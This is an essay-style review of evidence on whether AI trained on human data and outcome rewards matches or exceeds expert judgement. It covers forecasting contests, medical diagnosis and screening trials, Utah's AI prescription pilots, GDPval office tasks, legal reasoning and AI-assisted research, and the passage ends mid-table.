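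Smaller experiments separate the two contributions better. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with a small open model that had only been pretrained and already solved 71.6% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. Practising on 5,000 competition problems with an automatic check raised this to 79.8%, while copying 5,000 worked solutions lowered it to 65.8%. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer reasoning errors, not from tidier formatting. The model therefore had most of its final score before it received any reward.

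In programming, software tests check answers as a proof checker does in mathematics. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as superhuman at some exam-style mathematics and coding problems. Such problems are well suited to training on results because passing the tests is the whole task.

### New ability or better use of an old one?

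Yue and colleagues (2025) started a dispute by arguing, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that training on results only draws out what a model could already do. They compared trained models with the *base models* they started from, and found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on.

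Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, and after training it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt rises from about 26% to 48%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

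Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for both sides when they trained two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, and especially in mathematics, training raised the success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On BoxNet, however, a puzzle Qwen rarely solved at first, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

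They also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training, taking 16 answers to each question from each version. The trained version used fewer methods per question (2.7 on average, down from 3.2), but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is usually much faster. The base model had used binary search on a different question, so it might have used it here too if given more attempts.

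Other researchers are more confident that training adds something. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a small model trained on some puzzles got better at a puzzle of the same type that it had not practised, and suggests that training can create entirely new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model trained with a suitable curriculum can go beyond what its base model can do. But better scores on an unpractised puzzle could also come from using an existing method more often. The evidence mostly fits a middle position, in which training changes how often a model uses each of its methods and sometimes makes a very rare one common enough to matter.

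The dispute matters less for judgement than it seems to. Suppose a model recommends switching the coughing patient's blood-pressure drug in one answer out of ten. Training on whether patients recover could make that its usual answer, and the model would then do better than the average doctor without learning anything new about medicine. The model would find it much harder to learn to recommend a treatment that it never proposes.

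### Turning past events into training data

Forecasting world events requires judgement, but forecasts can be checked against what happened. Prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events, have archives of questions with known answers. A language model's training data stop at a certain date, so developers can ask it to predict later events that have already happened and score its answers immediately.

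The usual score is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a logarithmic score instead, which also rewards accurate probabilities but penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

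In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 machine-written ones. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date when betting was still open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeating them taught it the answers instead of how to forecast. The table shows the results on 1,265 later questions.

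| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's betting price | 0.151 |

The trained model closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. A version trained only on the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199, so the extra questions and the pooling of seven forecasts account for part of the gain.

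Training could also improve a model simply by making it write more careful answers. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) tested this by training some models on real outcomes and others on randomly assigned ones. The models trained on real outcomes were 7–10% more accurate than both the untrained models and those trained on random outcomes. This is good evidence that the models learned something from the outcomes themselves.

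The way forecasts are scored during training also affects how overconfident a model becomes. Standard reinforcement learning made Turtel and colleagues' model overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. The standard algorithm rescales the scores for each question, so a disastrous forecast scores little worse than a slightly poor one. When the researchers removed the rescaling, the share of these extreme forecasts fell to 8%.

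### Keeping the answers out

A model that has already seen the answers will appear to forecast well, so Turtel and colleagues set every test forecast after the last training question had been resolved. They also used another model to find and remove test questions whose headlines gave away later events. Finally, they kept only test questions that were due to close by the time they built the data set. Otherwise, a question such as "Will this happen before next year?" could have entered the test before its closing date only if the answer was yes.

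Chandak and colleagues generated their own forecasting questions, because people write too few and most have yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right half the time by luck. Their program turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. A second model removed hints from the wording. When the researchers skipped this step, training made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints. The model could consult fixed monthly archives of news, up to a month before each question was resolved, but not search engines, since websites update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events. After training, their small model was competitive with much larger commercial ones on questions from May to August 2025.

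In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model run its own searches during training, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. They trained it on 2,113 questions about events after the model's release. It then scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, an older commercial model, at 0.256. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had selected ones on which bettors were undecided, but the betting price still scored 0.189. Training made the model's stated probabilities more realistic and stopped it from leaving a fifth of the questions unanswered, but it did not make the model useful for forecasting close calls.

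### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. But four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system.

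The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have consistently outperformed others at forecasting. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One of these, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, so they may require more judgement than questions about economic statistics.

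The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are no longer being compared with people forecasting at the same time. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

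Live contests avoid that problem. In August, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI system was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems.

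The best AI systems have therefore roughly caught up with the best people at this kind of judgement, but outcome training is only one possible reason. Cassi's system also searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. We can't tell from a contest between complete systems how much each part contributes.

These contests also leave out the kind of forecast that most decisions need. Alexander lists *conditional* forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A doctor deciding whether to switch a patient's drug needs forecasts of this kind, one of whether the cough would clear if she switched and one of whether it would clear if she didn't. A model can learn ordinary forecasting well from an archive of past events, because whether each event happened doesn't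 depend on what the model predicts. For treatments, though, the archive contains the result of only one choice per patient.

### Learning which research will matter

Researchers have to choose which problems are worth years of work, and the results may take just as long to appear. Citations to published papers provide a substitute for those results, because anyone can count them.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other. They gave a model the titles and abstracts and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper whichever was shown first. The trained model did about as well (83.1%)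 on papers from 2025, published after those it had trained on, so it hadn't merely memorised which papers were famous.

They then used this model as the judge while training another to propose research ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also trained an idea generator on predicted citations, and it did better than models trained only to copy. In both studies the improvement was in estimated impact, and nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked.

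*IdeaTaste* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026, and finds that the models fall well short of human research communities. However, the test measures how closely a model's choices resemble researchers' choices, and a proposal that nobody pursued might have been a bad idea or one the whole field overlooked.

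Citations have a similar weakness, because they record what other researchers found worth mentioning. They are more informative than a reviewer's opinion because they come later and from many more people. But if a mistaken idea is fashionable in a field, a model trained on the field's citations will learn to recommend that idea.

### Does practice on checkable problems carry over?

If reasoning is a general skill, practising it on mathematics might improve a model's advice about coughs, even though nobody follows up the patients. Yin and colleagues tested whether such practice carries over to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of the same small model on 5,000 examples each. For the chat scores in the table, a language model compared each copy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

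| Training | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Copying worked mathematics solutions | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Copying conversations | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics problems, automatic check | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat prompts, scored by a reward model | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training a model on mathematics improved its conversation a great deal, although nothing in the training rewarded good conversation. But training on chat prompts with a reward model improved conversation much more, and raised the mathematics score almost as much (to 79.2%, compared with 79.8%). Using a larger number of checkable problems didn't close the gap, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, from a wide range of subjects, scored only 30.3 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval.

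Part of the jump from 4.3 to 29.9 probably comes from learning basic habits, such as finishing an answer and keeping to the question, since the original model had learned only to continue text. The larger Olmo model already had those habits, and its AlpacaEval score fell after the final stage of training, which used mostly checkable tasks. A language model's preference between two replies is also a weak test of judgement.

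Other experiments give mixed results on how far the benefits carry over to other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over better than training on worked solutions, which often made models worse at tasks that required little reasoning. *X-Reasoner* (2025) reports that mathematics practice helped in other fields, while practice on medical exam questions helped with medicine but not consistently with mathematics. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice made a model's confidence more realistic on unrelated tests as well.

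However, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on identical mathematics problems and found that the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. They offer a simple explanation in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Practice makes the strategies that worked in mathematics more likely on any problem the model treats as similar. This helps if the new task needs those strategies and does harm if they replace better ones. For example, training on mathematics might favour working towards a single definite answer, whereas a doctor assessing an unexplained cough should often keep several possibilities open.

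*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) suggests that skill at exam questions does not reliably make a model good at forecasting.

Almost all these experiments score the model's work on the new task using exam answers or another model's opinion, because there is no other way to score work that nobody can check. A better test would use decisions whose outcomes the researchers know but withhold from training. For instance, they could train a model on mathematics alone and see whether it becomes better at predicting which defendants released on bail return to court.

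### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious case for learning from results. They argue that AI has already absorbed most of the useful text that people have written, and that this text can't contain valuable theorems or medicines that nobody has discovered yet. They conclude that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own experience.

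They object to expert ratings mainly because the expert judges an action before seeing its consequences, so a model can't discover a good strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want *grounded* rewards instead, which are signals from the world such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a patient's resting heart rate. People can supply these signals too. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good is reporting a result, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting one. By the same reasoning, a patient's report that she has stopped coughing is a better reward than a senior physician's opinion of the treatment plan.

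"Welcome to the Era of Experience" illustrates the danger of relying on human thought by imagining an AI trained on the ideas of its time. Three hundred years ago, it would have explained physics in Newton's terms, and a thousand years ago in religious ones. People moved beyond each set of ideas by running experiments and observing the results. An AI that can't do the same will, according to the paper, become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

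Silver and Sutton imagine systems, such as a health assistant connected to a wearable device, that would follow a person for months or years. The user would state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a second network would turn it into a combination of measurements. If the user became unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the combination. This is a sensible response to the problem of proxies, though it depends on the user noticing that something has gone wrong.

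The argument is convincing about errors that everyone shares. AlphaGo Zero found moves that professionals had not known, and copying radiologists' grades would not have revealed the painful knee damage that those grades left out. The argument is less convincing as a claim that human data impose a hard limit, because models have outperformed the people they copied by removing noise or combining what different people know.

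### Slow results, risky trials and simulated patients

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A clinic that treated 1,000 coughing patients a year would need 4,900 years to collect as many results, and each would take eight weeks to arrive. Silver and Sutton accept that the real world limits the pace of learning, and cite drug trials, which nobody can complete overnight.

The forecasting experiments suggest that a model first trained on human writing may not need millions of results. Turtel and colleagues got a measurable but moderate improvement from 10,000 real questions, and a large group of hospitals could follow up 10,000 patients with a cough. But a model learning about treatments would also have to deal with not knowing how patients would have done on treatments they didn't get.

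To get those missing results, a model has to try treatments that may be worse, and some could injure patients. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when a system acts alone over long periods, and that a system that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. They reply that the system could notice people's distress and change its behaviour, but admit there is no guarantee that it would. In medicine, a controlled trial would be safer, though slower and more expensive.

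Simulation avoids both the waiting and the harm, but its value depends on how well the simulator matches reality. In Go, the match is exact because the simulator only has to follow the rules of the game. A simulated patient is built on assumptions about how coughs respond to treatment. If the designers believe that inhalers usually work, the simulated patients will recover when they get inhalers, and a model that practises on them will learn to prescribe inhalers. Millions of simulated consultations would reinforce this habit without testing whether the designers were right.

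Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning systems never progressed from simulations to open-ended real problems. They propose that an AI system build its own model of the world and keep correcting it against what happens. To correct its predictions about the coughing patient, someone would still have to find out whether she got better.

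## How does AI now compare with experts in judgement-heavy work?

Acemoglu predicts that AI will end up near the average practitioner in work like diagnosing a cough. Forecasting already looks like an exception, since the best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. But in forecasting, events eventually show who was right. In medicine, law and office work, researchers often compare AI with professionals by asking other professionals to mark the answers, and markers can't reliably recognise a model better than they are.

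### When experts write the answer key

In an invented example, a panel of specialists reads the notes of 100 patients with a cough and diagnoses each one. The panel is right about 80 patients and wrong about 20, but nobody knows which 20. Researchers use the panel's diagnoses as the answer key to test two models and a doctor.

| | Patients diagnosed correctly | Answers that match the key |
|---|---|---|
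| Model that copies the panel | 80 | 100 |
| Typical doctor | 78 | 94 |
| Better model | 90 | 80 |

The doctor is right about 76 of the 80 patients the panel diagnosed correctly. She read the same textbooks as the panel, so she repeats its mistakes for 18 of the other 20. The better model is right about 75 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, and repeats the panel's mistakes for the remaining five. It diagnoses the most patients correctly, 90 out of 100, but gets the lowest mark because it agrees with the panel on only 80.

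A perfect model would also score 80%, because it would disagree with the panel about every patient the panel got wrong. Anyone who scores higher than the key's own accuracy must have repeated some of its errors. More generally, if the key is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a model's true accuracy can differ from its score by up to *e* in either direction. With this key, a model that scores 40% is right about at most 60% of patients, so a score that low is enough to show that the model is bad. A model that scores 85% could be right about anywhere from 65% to 95% of patients.

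Answer keys written by experts are useful until a model is about as good as the people who wrote them. The network that learned to predict knee pain would have failed a test scored against experts' answers.

Researchers can avoid the problem by waiting to see what happens to the patients. They can also reduce it by showing an expert two unlabelled answers and asking which is better. The better answer can then win even if the expert would not have thought of it, but only if she recognises that it is better.

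### Diagnosis from written cases

Confirmed diagnoses are close to outcome data, because they usually rest on tests that the first doctor didn't have. *A Super-Learner with Large Language Models for Medical Emergency Advising* (2025) used them to score five language models on real emergency cases. Each model's first choice was right in 58–65% of cases, and a simple program that combined their answers reached 70%. At least one of the five was right in 85% of cases, so much of the remaining difficulty was choosing among their answers.

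Twelve experienced emergency physicians read ten of the cases, picked at random, and were right 41% of the time on average. The models did much better, but ten cases are too few for a precise comparison. The physicians also had to work from a file, whereas in an emergency room they could have examined the patient, asked questions and ordered tests.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports five experiments that compared a language model with a baseline of hundreds of physicians on difficult written cases. The tasks included listing possible diagnoses, estimating probabilities and deciding how to manage the patient. Expert physicians marked the answers.

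The same researchers then picked patients at random from the emergency room of a large teaching hospital in Boston. They asked the model and board-certified physicians for second opinions at three points: on arrival, after a doctor's first evaluation, and on admission to the hospital. On arrival, when the least information was available, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one for about two-thirds of patients, compared with about half for each of two physicians. The model dates from 2024, so the best current models would probably do better.

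These results are strong evidence against the prediction of average performance, at least for diagnosis from written information. They are weaker evidence about treatment, because a scan can usually show whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung, but scores for managing a patient depend on what the graders would have done.

Written cases also suit a language model because somebody has already decided what was worth writing down. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk about testing AI, a model that matches experts in a test may not match them in actual use. The talk describes tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which the human experts know their field but have little context for the particular task. A family doctor who has treated a patient for ten years has a lot of context, which a test based on written cases doesn't measure.

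### Trials that follow the patients

Physicians can rate care as better without much visible change in how patients fare. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their decisions. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the assistant. Of the patients those clinicians saw, 3.8% later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so even a real improvement in care would be hard to detect from patients' reports.

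Breast screening offers a clearer test, because a missed cancer is usually discovered later. MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national screening programme, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program first gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas.

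In earlier results, reported in The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group, and screening found 29% more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. But finding more cancers isn't always better for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

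The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, of Radboud University Medical Centre, and colleagues reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's summary, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

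Several news reports overstate this as a 12% cut. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether screening with AI was meaningfully worse, and it wasn't. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were advanced or aggressive. That is reassuring, but it is based on even fewer cases.

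MASAI compared a radiologist supported by AI with two radiologists. It suggests that, for most scans, the program can replace the second reader without harming patients. A second reader is an ordinary working radiologist, so AI seems at least as useful as the average practitioner on this task. The trial can't show how the program would do without a radiologist.

Reading a mammogram also takes less judgement than treating a cough. The radiologist answers a narrow question, most of the evidence is in the image, and a biopsy can check a suspected cancer within days. Researchers could run a similar trial for coughs by randomly assigning patients to a doctor's treatment plan or a model's and asking them eight weeks later whether they had recovered. That trial would be harder to run because patients would have to accept treatment chosen by a model.

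### Utah tests AI by asking physicians

Utah is letting AI make some treatment decisions, with physicians' agreement as the main safeguard. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first pilot, in which an AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as diabetes, depression and high blood pressure. Physicians check its decisions for the first 250 patients as it makes them, and review the next 1,000 afterwards.

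Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests.

The 91% agreement is a good sign for safety, because physicians are likely to catch an obviously dangerous renewal. But it doesn't show who was right in the other 65 cases. The AI may have missed a reason to stop the drug, or the physicians may have been too cautious. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a good result. The state has begun an independent review.

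In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots, covering prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot goes furthest, because the AI, made by Nolla Health, chooses a new treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

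This is a sensible way to prevent harm, but it could block a useful innovation. If the AI found that a cheap cream worked better than the one most doctors prefer, reviewers would count each prescription for it as a disagreement. Acne would be a good condition for measuring results instead of agreement, because it is visible and patients could send a photograph after a few months. With enough follow-up, Utah could learn which prescriptions worked, in addition to which ones physicians liked.

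### Office work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to compare AI with professionals across the economy. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in sectors including finance, government, healthcare and manufacturing. A task would take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and each requires a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert.

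In updated results, the best model's work won or tied in roughly 74% of comparisons, well above the 50% that would mean parity. This is less impressive than it sounds because the figure includes ties. A model that won 40% of comparisons, tied 34% and lost 26% would score the same as one that won 74% outright.

GDPval compares AI's work with that of experts who have years of experience, so parity is a higher standard than matching the average practitioner. But the judge can't see what happened when someone used the work, so a business plan could be rated better than a colleague's and still lose money.

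Presentation may influence the judges. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* breaks down the 2025 results by file type. Claude Opus 4.1, the leading model at the time, won 14% of comparisons for plain text, 45% for Excel spreadsheets and 48% for PowerPoint slides. GPT-5 won 22% for plain text and 36% for spreadsheets. Judges may reward attractive formatting, or the plain-text tasks may have come from different jobs or been harder for models. Asking experts to judge the same content with and without formatting would distinguish between these explanations.

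More recent rankings are less useful for comparing AI with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models against one another by Elo score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,830. With a 36-point lead, Opus 5.5 should win about 55% of comparisons between the two, and their margins of error overlap. Elo scores can keep rising as long as models improve on one another, but the gap between two models doesn't show how far either is above or below a professional.

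Models look much weaker when their answers are graded for correctness than when they are compared with someone else's. On a test of professional spreadsheets in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best score, 38.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3%. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits if its tests expose weaknesses that more data could fix. The scores also have no human baseline, so we can't tell whether accountants working under the same conditions would do better or worse.

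Both kinds of test can be accurate. Suppose a financial analyst and a model each prepare a forecast that contains a mistake. A judge might prefer the model's forecast because it is clearer and more complete, while a strict marker would fail both.

### Judges and the law

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a fictional war crimes appeal that other researchers had used in an experiment with 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to behave more like the judges, and none worked.

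People who think courts should apply the law consistently will prefer GPT-4o's decisions, but those who think judges should use discretion when strict application would be unjust may prefer the judges' decisions. Later events don't show which of them decided the appeal correctly.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a case with a clearer legal answer, a car accident dispute that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. If the researchers had used the judges' rulings as the answer key, they would have marked GPT-5 wrong nearly half the time.

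This result is striking because GPT-5 learned largely from what people wrote. Legal writing may state the rules more consistently than judges follow them, so GPT-5 could outperform judges by copying textbooks and published opinions instead of courtroom decisions. But the experiment covers only one invented dispute and supplies the facts, so it doesn't test the part of a trial judge's work that involves deciding which witnesses to believe.

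### Choosing what to research

Deciding which research is worth doing may be the hardest of these tasks to score, because rejected projects never produce results. AI companies are a useful source of evidence, since they have the best models and strong reasons to use them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, concludes that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research and development, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the work as a whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

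That figure fits the idea that AI is better at carrying out tasks than at choosing them, but it doesn't measure judgement directly. A person may have spent hours correcting the AI's approach or a few seconds telling it which file to edit. Company rules may require people to take part even when the AI would have chosen well. The figure also lacks a human baseline, which matters because a new engineer's changes would probably need a lot of guidance from colleagues too.

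In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile fully with the safety report. AI could have become more useful in the weeks between the two, or it could be speeding up particular steps without yet having much effect on the whole process. An executive promoting new products also has a reason to sound more optimistic than a safety report.

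Outside AI companies, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for checking AI's output. When ideas become easier to produce, choosing which to test matters more. The backlog also means that many of the ideas AI helps to produce have no results yet, so researchers can't use them to judge whether AI chooses well.

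A fairer test would give models and scientists the same proposals for experiments that a laboratory had already run but not published. Both would pick the ones they thought most likely to work, and their choices would be checked against the laboratory's results. The test would cover only experiments that somebody had thought worth running, but it would not rely on another scientist's opinion to judge the choices.

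### Better than the average, or better than the best?

The evidence is good enough to reject average performance as a general rule, but it rarely shows how AI compares with the best professionals.

| Work | What decided who was right | AI and the average professional | AI and the best professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnosis from written information | Mostly confirmed diagnoses | AI better | Unclear |
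| Breast screening (AI with a radiologist) | Cancers that appeared later | At least as good as two radiologists | Not tested |
| Renewing prescriptions | The company's physicians | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Office tasks | Experts' preferences | Experts usually prefer or tie the best AI | Unclear |
| Applying the law to a car accident | The legal rule | AI better | Can't tell |
| Choosing research | No agreed measure | Can't tell | Can't tell |

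Finding the best professional takes far more data than estimating the average. Suppose all 12 emergency physicians had been equally skilled, each with a 41% chance of solving any of the ten cases. There would still be a 54% chance that at least one of them solved seven or more, matching or beating the combined models' 70%. To distinguish skill from luck, researchers would need each physician to diagnose perhaps 100 cases, and even then luck would typically move a score by about five percentage points.

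GDPval has a similar limit, because it compares a model's work with only one expert's on each task. A model that was better than 74% of experts and worse than the rest would win 74% of its comparisons, but so could a model that matched the best expert on most tasks and made a serious mistake on the others. An employer might be happy to replace an average consultant with either model, but would want to know which of the two it had before replacing its best consultant.

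Forecasting contests allow this comparison because they score named individuals on many questions with known answers. Hospitals could do something similar by recording each physician's first diagnosis and comparing it with the confirmed one.

The models also learned from ratings and automatic checks, so beating the average doesn't show that copying alone was enough. Acemoglu's prediction about AI's performance looks wrong for diagnosis from written cases. But he could still be right on the narrower point that a model needs information beyond typical decisions to make much better ones. The strongest results come from tasks where such information is plentiful. Medical textbooks, for example, describe thousands of confirmed diagnoses but contain far less about which of two reasonable treatments would have helped a particular patient with a cough.

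## Does an AI trained on human choices add anything to the human it advises?

Acemoglu's last premise is that a model that has learned what people already do will give workers few insights they lack. If so, even an accurate model can be a poor adviser. Suppose a doctor and a model each correctly predict, for 80 of 100 patients, whether a cough will clear within eight weeks. If they are wrong about the same 20 patients, the doctor gains nothing by consulting the model, because it agrees with her whenever she is wrong. She gains more if they are wrong about different patients, because they then disagree whenever either is wrong, which gives her a reason to look again.

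### Accuracy and new information

*Complementarity* in a single decision means that a human and an AI together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) measures this by the average size of their errors. Improving on the human alone is a lower standard, often called *augmentation*. Clinicians in the Nairobi study made fewer errors with an AI assistant than their colleagues did without one, but nobody tested the AI alone, so we can't tell whether the clinicians added anything to it.

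Complementarity doesn't imply good decisions. A doctor who is right about 30 patients in 100 and a model that is right about 35 achieve complementarity if they are right about 40 together. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that the definition doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time it takes to achieve, and that researchers can measure complementarity only once they have the right answers.

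Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, distinguish the value of an AI's prediction on its own from its *marginal value*, which is how much it could improve the decisions of someone who already has information of her own. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, too low to justify a risky treatment. If both flag the patient for unrelated reasons, the chance is 83%. But if the AI always reproduced the doctor's answer, its flag would add no information and the chance would stay at 6.5%.

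### How much a second estimate helps

Suppose the doctor and the model each estimate how many weeks a cough will last. Neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors have the same variance, σ². Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The error of the average estimate is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

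(σ² + σ² + 2*r*σ²) / 4 = σ² · (1 + *r*) / 2

The table shows what this means if each estimate is typically two weeks out.

| Error correlation *r* | Variance of the average, compared with one estimate | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 1.0 weeks |
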